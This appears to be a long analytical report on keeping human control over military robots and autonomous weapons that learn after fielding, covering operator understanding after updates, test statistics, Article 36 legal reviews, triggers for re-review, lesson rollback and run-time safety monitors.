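Wood thinks people can control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand, even if nobody can intervene after launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their machines. The commander can also restrict its range and flying time, require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings it must not strike. Wood regards a weapon used this way as an extension of the commander's will, even if it sometimes hits the wrong thing, because the commander understood the risk and took precautions.

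The precautions work only because the commander knows about the bulldozers. If the weapon keeps learning and begins to mistake buses for tanks, using it at night still protects the farmers but not passengers on night buses. Wood suggests that nobody should deploy weapons that learn in the field. His objection applies less strongly to weapons that engineers retrain between missions, provided that commanders learn the limits of each version before they use it.

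Learning also affects some limits more than others. A drone with enough fuel for five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away, whatever it has learned. A confidence threshold is less dependable because the policy being updated also produces the confidence score. If a weapon may attack only when it is at least 90% confident, and an update makes it 95% confident that tractors are tanks, it can attack tractors without breaking the rule.

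Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that people can control autonomous weapons because the weapons always operate within bounds. Naval guns such as the Goalkeeper, for instance, automatically fire at any object, even a friendly one, that matches the speeds and angles of approach operators have set. For a learning weapon, this argument holds only if the weapon can't change those bounds by learning.

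Amoroso and Tamburrini consider limits set in advance inadequate even for most weapons that don't change. A newer version of Israel's Harpy can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar, and in that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. They would accept such limits only if the area and time were so small that a person was clearly still making the targeting decisions. The British armed forces had a similar objection to the Brimstone missile, which could search for targets by itself inside a designated area. Using it this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

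In her Modern War Institute article, Trabucco looks for control at three stages of a weapon's life: design, the planning of an operation, and the engagement itself. She imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone attacks while the operator is still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it would be a mistake to consider only the operator's control, because developers and planners had already decided what the drone could do and where. She does not claim that control at all three stages is enough for meaningful control. A sergeant who retrains a fielded robot doesn't fit neatly into her stages, because the sergeant does part of the developers' work during an operation.

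### Constant care and the power to override

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. It is unclear whether this duty rules out a weapon that nobody can supervise. The lawyer David Akerson argues that when machine autonomy replaces human input, the force still owes the duty but can no longer carry it out itself. Hua, by contrast, finds the duty too vague to set a clear minimum of human control, and argues that it could even require armed forces to shield a learning weapon from human interference.

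In Hua's example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, which seems more lawful. She argues that the supervisor may have misread the situation, in which case the override harms the civilians it was meant to protect. As published, the example has Y causing fewer than ten casualties, which would make the supervisor right. Her argument works only if Y would cause more than ten.

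Hua takes AlphaGo Zero as a model. That program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and it found moves that people had overlooked. But every game of Go ends with a clear result, and the program could play as many games as it needed. A weapon may never receive data on how many civilians a strike killed, let alone how many would have died if it had selected another target.

Hua does accept a limit on learning weapons. Following the lawyer Alan Schuller, she says a weapon's compliance with international humanitarian law must be reasonably predictable. She adds that its makers should make compliance as predictable as feasible, and that testers should try the weapon with different operators because their reactions affect the outcome. This limit is harder to meet than it looks if the weapon learns in the field, because the prediction rests on tests, and those tests become less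 relevant each time the weapon learns something new.

Peter Margulies, another lawyer whom Hua discusses, considers it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or puts them at greater risk. The answer may change as a weapon learns. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 strikes, and its supervisor stops half of the wrong ones but also redirects 3% of the right ones to wrong targets.

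| Wrong strikes among the weapon's 1,000 proposals | Wrong strikes if nobody can override | Wrong strikes with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 39 |
| 100 | 100 | 77 |

When the weapon's error rate is 2%, the supervisor does more harm than good. If the weapon learns something wrong and its error rate rises to 10%, the same supervisor prevents 23 wrong strikes. Hua's case for removing the override therefore depends on knowing the weapon's current error rate, which is hard to establish if the weapon keeps changing. Margulies would keep the override and have the weapon request human review in riskier places, such as cities.

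### What operators know after an update

People who work with a machine build a mental model of what it does well and where it fails. An update can make this model wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a program can become more accurate while the team of person and program gets worse. People had learned when to trust the old version, and the new one made mistakes in cases they no longer checked.

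Suppose a robot judges 100 vehicles, 80 in the open and 20 partly hidden. The old version gets only the hidden vehicles wrong, and it gets all 20 wrong. Its operator has learned this, so he checks the hidden vehicles himself and gets them right. The new version is right about all the hidden vehicles but wrong about ten in the open.

| | Robot alone | Robot and operator |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 right | 100 right |
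| New version, operator still checks only hidden vehicles | 90 right | 90 right |

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. In their tests on three civilian tasks (predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk), standard training methods did not produce compatible updates by themselves. Adding a penalty for new errors during training improved compatibility, but there was a trade-off with accuracy. For the 12 robots, telling soldiers that the new version is ten points better would be accurate but unhelpful, because they need to know that it now makes mistakes in the open.

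Operators may also fail to act on errors they could see because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Hua expects machine learning to make this bias worse, because people know the software is sophisticated but can't follow its reasoning. She also describes a reverse automation bias, in which people intervene because a correct decision looks strange. An update could cause both biases in the same operator, who might accept new errors because the old version was reliable and reject improvements because they are unfamiliar.

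Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers react the same way, a short course on a robot could make them trust it too much. But the participants came from the general public, and the experiment did not test how people adjust to a system that keeps learning.

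Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made. Wood similarly argues that when software recommends targets, people who see the recommendation first may stop exercising their own judgement, even though they make the final decision. He thinks a soldier who approves recommended targets out of habit may have less control than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon within carefully chosen limits.

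### Does teaching a robot help a person predict it?

The sergeant chose the routes and marked the vehicles, and so should understand the robots better than the other soldiers do, but may still overestimate what they have learned. Most of the beginners in Sena and Howard's study overestimated what their robot arm had learned, unless a screen showed them where it would succeed. Seeing what the robot could do after the lessons seems to have helped.

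*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) supports this with an experiment in which 36 people trained a robot to drill in screws that they placed. Some participants swapped roles with the robot in a simulation, demonstrating its job and then watching it attempt theirs. Others rated its actions. When they later worked with the robot, those who had swapped roles spent 41% less time idle and 71% more time working simultaneously with it than those who had rated its actions. They also trusted the robot more, and their understanding of the task matched the robot's more closely.

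These results don't show whether teaching a robot helps people forecast its behaviour or only makes them more confident. The participants who swapped roles coordinated well on the task they had practised, but they may not have been able to predict what the robot would do on a different one. To test this, researchers could show teachers new situations, ask what the robot will do and how sure they are, then compare their answers with those of people who had only operated it. If both groups were right 80% of the time, but teachers felt 95% sure and operators felt 80% sure, teaching would have raised only confidence.

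Soldiers in a Dutch study also expected to trust robots more as they gained experience. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), eight soldiers used a virtual reality laboratory with a treadmill to walk through a search and rescue mission after an explosion in a block of flats. An unarmed robot dog, of a kind that might exist in about eight years, accompanied them. The scenario assumed teams of three soldiers and five robots. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on what mattered to them in such a mission.

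Several soldiers considered human control important but did not want to approve many of the robot's activities. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They found it hard to tell whether a robot they could see was theirs or the enemy's. In the workshop, they said people should remain responsible and robots should only assist. They expected trust to develop slowly as the robots improved, and to be easy to lose. They valued training, but thought soldiers and robots would also have to learn about each other on the job.

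The study recorded the expectations of eight people, and no robot learned during it. It is still useful for robots that do learn, because it separates how much control soldiers feel they have from whether they have the expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make good decisions. A soldier who has worked with a robot for months could still feel in control the morning after an update while being poorly equipped to make good decisions.

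### Time to intervene and robots per supervisor

Even an operator who understands the current version needs time to use that knowledge. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens, and recommend combining the two. Prior control gives people longer to think, but they know less about the circumstances. When a robot keeps learning, decisions made in advance can also go out of date because the robot has changed.

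The number of robots also limits how much time an operator has for each decision. If each of the 12 robots flags ten vehicles an hour and the soldier needs 20 seconds to judge each one, a single soldier supervising them all is busy for

12 × 10 × 20 = 2,400 seconds

of every hour, or two-thirds of the time. This sounds manageable. But if the flags arrive at random, each waits an average of another 20 seconds before the soldier gets to it. The average decision then comes 40 seconds after the flag, far too late for the vehicle in Trabucco's example. With 18 robots, the soldier would have no spare time at all, and the queue would keep growing.

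An update can also overload the soldier without adding any robots. If the sergeant's lesson makes each robot flag 20 vehicles an hour instead of 10, the soldier would need 80 minutes to judge an hour's flags, and would have to rush or leave some unchecked. An army that sets a maximum number of robots per supervisor would have to recalculate it whenever an update changes how often the robots need a human decision.

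A robot that attacks unless someone stops it is hard to supervise for different reasons. In her Modern War Institute article, Trabucco notes that operators may struggle to keep pace with a fast system, especially a swarm, and to stay alert when a slow one does nothing for hours. An inactive robot also gives its operator few chances to see how it behaves, so the operator may not discover what an update changed until the robot attacks.

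## How can a weapon that changes after fielding be tested and legally reviewed?

Testers are supposed to find out what an update changed before the weapon's next attack, and lawyers are supposed to decide whether soldiers may use the updated weapon. Both traditionally do most of this work once, before a weapon enters service, so it cannot cover what the weapon later learns from its operators.

The statistics of testing apply equally to unarmed robots and weapons, but the legal reviews cover weapons and some of the equipment that helps people find targets.

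### What a test without failures proves

Suppose an army wants evidence that the policy on the sergeant's robots wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 of the vehicles it should leave alone. Testers show it such vehicles one at a time and count a failure whenever it flags one. If the policy fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

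(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim 95% confidence, the testers need enough trials that a policy failing once in 1,000 times would have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. So 0.999ⁿ can be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The policy has to get through all 2,995 trials without a failure. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740.

An error rate of one in 1,000 may still be too high. If 12 robots each pass ten civilian vehicles an hour, together they will wrongly flag one about every eight hours. Yet a policy that errs once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, can easily fail the test, because it has a 78% chance of erring at least once in 2,995 trials.

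The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If testers collect 2,995 images by filming 30 vehicles, and the policy gets every image of a given vehicle right or every one wrong, they have run only 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in ten. If the testers filmed in a desert, the result is little evidence of how the policy would perform in a village.

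A test result applies to one version of the policy, meaning one exact set of numbers. Software can compute a short code, called a checksum, from those numbers, and a technician can use it to confirm that a robot still carries the tested version. A different checksum shows that the numbers have changed, but not whether the change matters.

If the unit copies one policy to 12 robots, 2,995 trials cover all of them, apart from differences in their cameras and other hardware. If the 12 robots each learn separately, the testers have 12 policies to examine and need

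12 × 2,995 = 35,940

trials. At two minutes a trial, one test range working around the clock would need about 50 days, compared with just over four for a single policy. Even then, the testers could not be 95% confident in all 12 at once. If every robot failed once in 1,000 times, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them passed by luck. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 5,500 trials per robot.

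### How much of the old evidence still counts

Testing the weapon from scratch after every update is safest, but few armies could do this for a weapon that changes weekly. Testers can reuse what they already know in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that the update may make false.

In a regression test, software runs the old and new versions on the same stored cases and lists the differences. This can do more than catch new faults. The new version can fail on a case only if the old version also failed on it or if the two versions disagree, so

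new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old version passed all 2,995 of its trials, so the testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If the old and new versions then agree on all of 29,956 other recorded cases, the testers can also be 95% confident that the two disagree less than once in 10,000 cases. Together, these results give 90% confidence that the new version's failure rate is below 1.1 in 1,000. The combined confidence is lower because either result could be due to chance. The comparison requires no new field trials, and nobody has to label the recordings.

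This works best for small updates, but the sergeant's lesson was meant to change what the robots flag. If the versions disagreed on 2% of cases, people would have to judge about 600 by hand. The recordings also have to resemble the places where the robots will work. Engineers who see the same stored cases after every update may tune the policy to pass them, even unintentionally, so testers need to keep adding new ones. Recordings also can't test driving properly, because a new version that steers differently will encounter views that aren't in them.

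Simulation can test driving because the simulated surroundings respond to what the robot does, and a computer can run thousands of trials overnight. But a robot that passes in simulation may still fail in the real world. Before relying on simulated results, testers need to estimate how often real results would differ, which requires real trials. A simulation also includes only the situations that somebody thought to put in.

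Bayesian statistics offers another method, in which testers count each old trial as a fraction w of a new one. After 2,995 clean trials of the old version, the new version needs roughly

2,995 × (1 − w)

clean trials of its own. That is about 1,498 if w is a half and 300 if w is 0.9. The calculation doesn't supply w. It is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and a unit in a hurry has a reason to choose a high number. The judgement is easiest to defend when engineers have confined the lesson to one part of the system. If a lesson retunes only a planner's settings for corridors, testers can repeat the corridor trials and keep their results for open ground.

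A robot that adjusts its policy in the middle of a mission leaves no time for any of this. Testers would have to examine the learning process instead. They could take many copies of the tested version, give each a different plausible series of lessons, and count how many end up with a bad policy. To show that fewer than one series in 1,000 produces a bad policy, they would need 2,995 series without a bad result. Testing each resulting policy in 2,995 trials would take about nine million trials in all, which is feasible only in simulation.

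### What the Pentagon requires after a change

Under U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, once an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has been through its initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate verification, validation, testing and evaluation to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The department does not mention machine learning in this rule, but it also does not limit the rule to changes that engineers write by hand. On a plain reading, the rule covers a control policy that changed because a sergeant drove the robot along some hedges, provided that the robot is part of a weapon system.

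Testers must use the best available methods on the software, including simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. They must also identify any new "operating states", which are values describing the system's status and might include searching, tracking and waiting for approval. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order additional tests of each new or revised state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need further operational testing.

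These provisions fit conventional software better than learned recognition. The sergeant's update could add tractors to the vehicles that the robot tracks without changing any operating state. The general duty to test would still apply, but the word "appropriate" lets officials decide how much testing to do. The rule also doesn't explicitly require testing to be finished before soldiers use the changed weapon, which matters a great deal if the weapon can change during a mission.

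The department also wants to be able to change weapons quickly. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data, and officials must verify before fielding that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. A program office therefore has to show that it can change the weapon quickly and will test whatever it changes.

### What a legal weapons review asks

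Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the duty begins as soon as the state studies the weapon, although a review at that stage can be lighter than later ones. A state that buys a weapon can't rely on a review by the seller or another government. If Britain acquired a weapon with a model trained on Ukrainian footage, it would have to conduct its own review, even if Ukraine had approved the weapon.

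The duty of legal review extends beyond weapons to other "means" of warfare, including equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes software that helps people identify targets. An unarmed robot that flags vehicles for attack would therefore need a review, but one that only carries supplies or finds its way along a road would not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the flagging robot might not be reviewed there unless it were an integral part of a weapon system.

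A review often ends in approval with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it. Like a test result, the checklist applies to only one version of the weapon.

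More than 170 states are party to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but both review weapons as a matter of policy. Some lawyers find a wider duty in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect and ensure respect for IHL. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that this duty suits learning systems better than Article 36 does, because it is not limited to new weapons or to the time before their use. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before fielding, but he considers it narrower than Article 36 in other respects, because it doesn't require reviews during early study and development and covers only IHL rather than all the international law that binds the state.

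Few states are known to carry out these reviews. The campaign group Article 36 put the number at fewer than 30 in 2016, and found that six had briefly outlined their procedures during the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Buchan puts it at fewer than 20, based on a 2019 source. The true number could be higher, because states tend to keep reviews secret. According to the ICRC's commentary, other parties to the protocol can ask a state about its procedures, but no international body checks whether it follows them. The campaign group also reported a lack of evidence that national reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. Secrecy could partly explain this too, since a state has little reason to announce that it nearly adopted an unlawful weapon.

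Some governments have become more open about how they review weapons. Australia's April 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception through their time in service, and officials from several governments described their national practice at a meeting in Geneva in March 2025. Goussac and Liivoja argue that states can build confidence by explaining when they carry out reviews and which standards they apply, without revealing any particular review.

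### Reviewing what the weapon decides

American reviewers traditionally ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. A rifle passes because the soldier who aims it can comply with the law. But if a weapon selects its own targets, its software does part of the soldier's job.

Sanders and Copeland (2020) conclude in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the traditional method of legal review is not enough for such weapons. In *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland proposes adding a "functional review", in which lawyers assess each function that targeting law regulates, such as telling a tank from a tractor. He also divides the review into stages. Lawyers would explain the law to the designers at the outset, determine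 whether the finished weapon is lawful, and monitor whether it remains lawful in use.

Other lawyers object that distinction, proportionality and precaution depend on circumstances, so the commander has to apply them during the attack. On this view, almost any weapon can be used lawfully or unlawfully, and a reviewer can't decide in advance how it will be used. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, find this separation between reviewing a weapon and judging its use questionable for autonomous weapons, because designers have already settled some of the questions that a commander would normally answer. The sergeant who trains the weapon after its legal review also settles some of them, which weakens the separation further.

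A functional review also needs a pass mark, but the law does not set one that testers can measure. An international tribunal required attackers to have a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, while at least two states have required "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Neither phrase specifies whether the acceptable error rate is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Testers would need 2,995 error-free trials to demonstrate the first rate and 29,956 to demonstrate the second. Some specialists would require the weapon to perform at least as well as a trained human operator. Testers could measure this, but they would have to test people in the same conditions, and a new version of the weapon could fall below the standard even if the previous one had exceeded it.

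Good test scores are not enough either. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes civilians from combatants so well, its compliance may be luck. Much of the information that could explain it belongs to the companies that make the software. Goussac and Liivoja note that trade secrets and concerns about liability can prevent the state from getting this information, even though the state remains responsible for the review.

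### Reviewing a weapon that learns in the field

Many specialists favour reviewing a learning weapon repeatedly after fielding, because a single review before use is unrealistic unless the weapon can learn very little. Lawyers would have to anticipate everything the weapon might encounter, everything it might learn as a result, and whether each possible outcome would be lawful. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi describe a growing consensus behind one such approach, "runtime verification", in which officials certify a weapon for a limited set of situations, developers monitor it in use, and regulators re-evaluate it when its behaviour changes.

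Periodic review after fielding conflicts with the purpose of Article 36, which is to stop an unlawful weapon before anyone uses it. If lawyers inspect a weapon every month and it learns unlawful behavior the day after an inspection, it may operate for weeks before they notice.

Legal scholars who study in-situ learning have suggested keeping reviews preventive by having each one cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. With monthly reviews, reviewers in January would approve the current weapon and every version it might become by February. This works only if engineers limit how far the weapon can change between reviews. The limit has to apply to the weapon's behaviour, because a small adjustment to a neural network's numbers can sometimes cause a large change in what the weapon does.

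The scholars also distinguish optimising a behaviour from modifying it. A weapon that learns to fire slightly ahead of a moving target achieves the same goal more efficiently, so it would not need another legal review unless the change increased the risk of unlawful harm. A weapon that learns to attack targets closer to civilians than the original review had assumed would need another review, even if the change made it better at destroying those targets.

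This distinction depends almost entirely on the condition about risk, because the robots' goal is still to flag military vehicles even if they have begun to flag tractors. Even firing ahead of a moving vehicle can change the risk, since the shot lands somewhere else if the vehicle brakes. Testers have to measure the risk before anyone can call a change an optimisation, so the distinction could reduce the number of legal reviews without saving much testing.

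William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, accepts a weapon that learns to detect civilians more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen constraints based on targeting law. A single update can do both. For example, after an update the weapon might recognise more civilians on foot but fewer on motorcycles, and an average detection rate across both groups would hide the loss.

Reviews in the field would be hard to do even with agreed rules. Lawyers and engineers would need access to weapons in combat, and 12 robots that learn separately could need 12 separate reviews. Researchers are working on weapons that send a report when changes from learning may call for a new review. A reviewer could learn from such a report that a robot now flags 2% more vehicles, but not whether the extra vehicles are lawful targets.

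### Tyres on tanks

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the U.S. Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, argues that when an enemy adapts, an autonomous weapon may need a software update within hours. It describes a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a May 2025 symposium on the future of warfare. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous targeting system no longer recognise them as military objectives. If legal review of the update took weeks, the enemy could have switched to another disguise by then.

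Whether the update is legally harmless depends on what else it makes the weapon recognise. A tank with tyres on it is still a tank, but the training software may learn to classify any large dark shape covered in tyres as a target. That could include scrapyard piles and heaps of silage, which farmers cover with plastic sheets weighed down by old tyres.

Field trials alone cannot show in a few hours that an updated weapon fails only rarely. At two minutes each, six hours allow 180 trials, and even if none failed, testers could conclude only that the failure rate is below about one in 60. It would be quicker to run the old and new versions on 30,000 recorded images and check everything that only the new version flags as a tank. If there were 300 such images, one person could check them in 100 minutes at 20 seconds each. The images would need to include farmyards and scrapyards, and testers would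 need separate footage of disguised tanks to see whether the update worked. If the new version also flagged silage heaps, commanders might still use it in places that have none.

It is unclear which American rules the update would trigger. According to the Lieber Institute article, one Pentagon directive requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, which would seem to include this one. An Army regulation sets a higher threshold. If soldiers' changes to a fielded weapon substantially alter its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion no longer holds and the Army's National Security Law Division must review the weapon again.

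Directive 3000.09 also requires autonomous weapons that needed approval from senior officials to get it again if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those in the earlier approval and fall outside its scope. Tyres on tanks are an adversarial countermeasure, and retraining changes an algorithm. But if the officials had approved a weapon that engineers would retrain against disguises, the update could fall within the scope of their approval. A semi-autonomous weapon, for which an operator picks each tank, doesn't need this approval.

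McKee and Colclough think the Army's centralised reviews can't keep up. They suggest that legal advisers in units could do preliminary reviews, with higher authorities giving final approval later. Headquarters could instead review a base system once and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. The division could also set up a board for urgent cases and use software to sort them.

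Of these, the review of a base system looks most useful for learning weapons, because lawyers could decide in advance which kinds of retraining it covers. A unit's legal adviser would know the local farms, but Buchan doubts that people on the battlefield would have the technical knowledge or access to experts needed to review complex AI. The adviser would at least need the list of images on which the two versions disagree. Software that identifies urgent cases could speed up reviews, but someone would still have to define which modifications matter.

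### When does an update need a new review?

States and lawyers broadly agree that a sufficiently modified weapon counts as new, but they don't agree on how much modification is enough. Boulanin and colleagues list four accepted reasons for a review: a state acquires a weapon for the first time, accepts a new legal obligation that affects its use, modifies it sufficiently, or receives new information about its performance or effects. New information could require a review even without an update, for example if soldiers found that the old version had been flagging silage heaps all along.

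For software, the main proposals would treat the tyre update differently.

| Proposed trigger | Would the tyre update need a review? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any modification of a weapon that has passed a review, the widest reading of the ICRC's guide | Yes | A weapon that learns weekly needs a review every week |
| A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects, the Army's rule | The use is the same, but the effects may not be | Soldiers may not know that the effects have changed |
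| A material change, judged case by case (Buchan) | Arguable | Reviewers may draw the line in different places |
| A change in behaviour that affects how IHL applies, which some states and experts suggest (Boulanin and colleagues) | Yes, if it changes what the weapon might mistake for a tank | States have not agreed what this means in practice |
| A new or greater risk to civilians, from the work on in-situ learning | Only if the risk rises | Testers must measure the risk first |

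Buchan's own examples are easier to judge than the tyres. Software that defends a state's own computer networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their networks, while a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects continuous review because he thinks only material changes make a weapon new. Copeland and the Australian guide favour oversight throughout a weapon's life. The two positions are closer than they appear if oversight means monitoring for material changes, because somebody has to watch a learning weapon to know when it has changed materially.

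The case for a low threshold is strongest for retraining between missions. Armies already do this, and Boulanin and colleagues said in 2021 that it had received too little attention. Several states had told the Geneva meetings that a weapon must not learn to override its commander's mission parameters, but few had discussed learning that stays within them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that delegates there have also worried about a draft that would bar machine learning from "significantly" modifying those parameters without human intervention.

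Any threshold based on the size of a change has a further weakness if reviewers compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose each update changes the weapon's decision on 1% of vehicles, which is below the threshold for review. After 50 updates, the weapon could treat up to half of all vehicles differently from the version the lawyers approved, without any update having triggered a review. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one that passed a full review, which requires the army to keep a working copy of that version and its test cases.

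## Should learning be frozen, approved step by step or left open in the field?

An army can forbid its robots and weapons to learn once they are in service, which avoids most retesting and repeat legal reviews. It can instead retrain them centrally between missions on recordings from the field. Or it can let units teach their own machines, either holding back each lesson until somebody approves it or letting the machine adapt at once within fixed limits. The table describes how these four arrangements could work. Most of its times are rough estimates, because armies say little about how long approval takes.

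| | Frozen after delivery | Central retraining | Approved field learning | Adaptation during a mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a soldier may teach | Nothing, but soldiers can report faults | Whatever engineers take from the soldier's recordings | Only the functions that the soldier has permission to change | Only settings that engineers left adjustable |
| Who approves | Testers and lawyers, before delivery | A central programme office | Someone in the unit other than the teacher for movement, and a higher authority for targeting | Nobody approves the lesson, but officials approve the method and its limits beforehand |
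| Time from lesson to use | Until the next upgrade, often years | Days to months | Hours to weeks | Seconds |
| What the army records | The delivered version | Recordings, labels, tests and versions | The same, plus the teacher, the teacher's reasons and the approver | A log of each change, which may stay on the robot until it returns |
| How a bad lesson is withdrawn | There is none, but faults stay until the upgrade | The office sends the fleet an earlier version | The unit restores an earlier version | The robot resets to its delivered settings |

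The closest published example of immediate adaptation is the online method that Wigness and colleagues demonstrated on an unarmed robot. It had no approval step, so the robot could drive using the results of a calculation that the 30-second limit had cut short. If the robot learned the wrong behavior, the operator corrected it by teaching it again. This is reasonable when a robot has strayed onto grass, but it is too late if a weapon has destroyed the wrong vehicle.

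Approved field learning needs a rule about who may teach. Any operator should be able to take control in an emergency, but the robot should record a lesson only from someone with permission to teach that function in that place and at that time. The teacher shouldn't approve the result. They also shouldn't choose the tests, since Sena and Howard's nursery workers gained little from picking their own test cases.

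### Limiting what a lesson can change

Engineers can give each adjustable setting a minimum and a maximum, and the software brings any learned value outside that range back within it. A minimum safety margin of 25 centimetres, for example, would have kept the APPLD maze lesson from reducing the margin near curved walls as far as it did. Limits on single settings may still allow dangerous combinations, such as a narrow margin learned near walls and a high speed learned in open space, so engineers also have to limit the combinations. The University of Texas at Austin reports in *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics* that researchers have since moved the APPL family of methods onto Army platforms.

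A written rule can also override a bad habit in the operator's demonstrations. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, trained a simulated Warthog, an unarmed four-wheeled robot, on ten drives by a person who preferred roads but often crossed gravel. They added a rule requiring at least a 90% probability that the robot would stay off gravel until it reached its goal. The robot avoided the gravel when trained with the rule but not when trained without it. The rule would still permit gravel on up to one run in ten, and the 90% is calculated from a model of the terrain, so the real figure could be lower if the model is wrong.

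Engineers can keep a driving lesson from changing a weapon's targeting by storing the two functions in separate models and letting the training software alter only the driving model. A technician can then confirm that the targeting model's checksum is the same before and after the lesson. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) concentrates on such modular designs partly because a person can tell what each component does. The separation fails if driving and targeting share a network that interprets camera images and the lesson retrains that network. In the robot that Wigness and colleagues built, lessons changed the terrain weights but not the image network. They planned to connect the image software directly to the learned rewards in later work, which would make the effects of a driving lesson harder to contain.

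A new version can also be tested in a shadow trial, where the approved version controls the robot while the new one receives the same images and records what it would have done. If 12 robots each pass ten vehicles an hour, an eight-hour day gives 960 comparisons. If the two versions disagree on 2% of them, a person has about 19 vehicles to examine. Like stored recordings, shadow trials can't test driving properly, so someone eventually has to let the new version drive, preferably on a closed course.

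### Withdrawing a bad lesson

A unit can withdraw a lesson only if it knows which versions contain it. The record for each version should list the version it came from, the lessons added, the teacher, the training settings, the test results, the approver and the robots that received it. The Pentagon already requires some of this from programmers who use AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions and software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. It's unclear whether a sergeant's recordings would count as a significant dataset.

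Restoring an earlier version is quick if every robot keeps a copy, but it also removes any good lessons learned since. Suppose a unit adds one lesson in each of five versions and then discovers that lesson 3 was bad. Restoring version 2 loses lessons 4 and 5 as well. To keep them, a technician has to retrain version 2 on lessons 4 and 5, and somebody has to approve the result as a new version.

Retraining from version 5 without the bad recording may not be enough, because that version's numbers still reflect the recording. The terrain-weight method should reach an equally good answer from any starting point if the calculation runs to the end, but with a 30-second limit it may stop before the recording's influence is gone. A large neural network may not reach an equally good answer from every starting point, even without a time limit.

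A robot that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to revert to an earlier version of its software. Engineers could give each new version an expiry time, after which the robot reverts to the last fully tested version unless an operator renews the new one. The operator would need to know when this will happen, since the robot's behaviour will change again.

### A simple controller that takes over

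In run-time assurance, a small program watches the learned policy and replaces it with a simple controller before the machine crosses a limit. It works in a cycle:

1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the robot within its limits if the robot obeyed that command for one more cycle.
3. If so, the robot carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over, for example by braking in a straight line.
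4. The monitor records the takeover and returns control only when the robot is safely inside the limits again.

For a boundary such as the edge of a minefield, the monitor has to act at a distance of at least

d = vt + v²/(2b) + e

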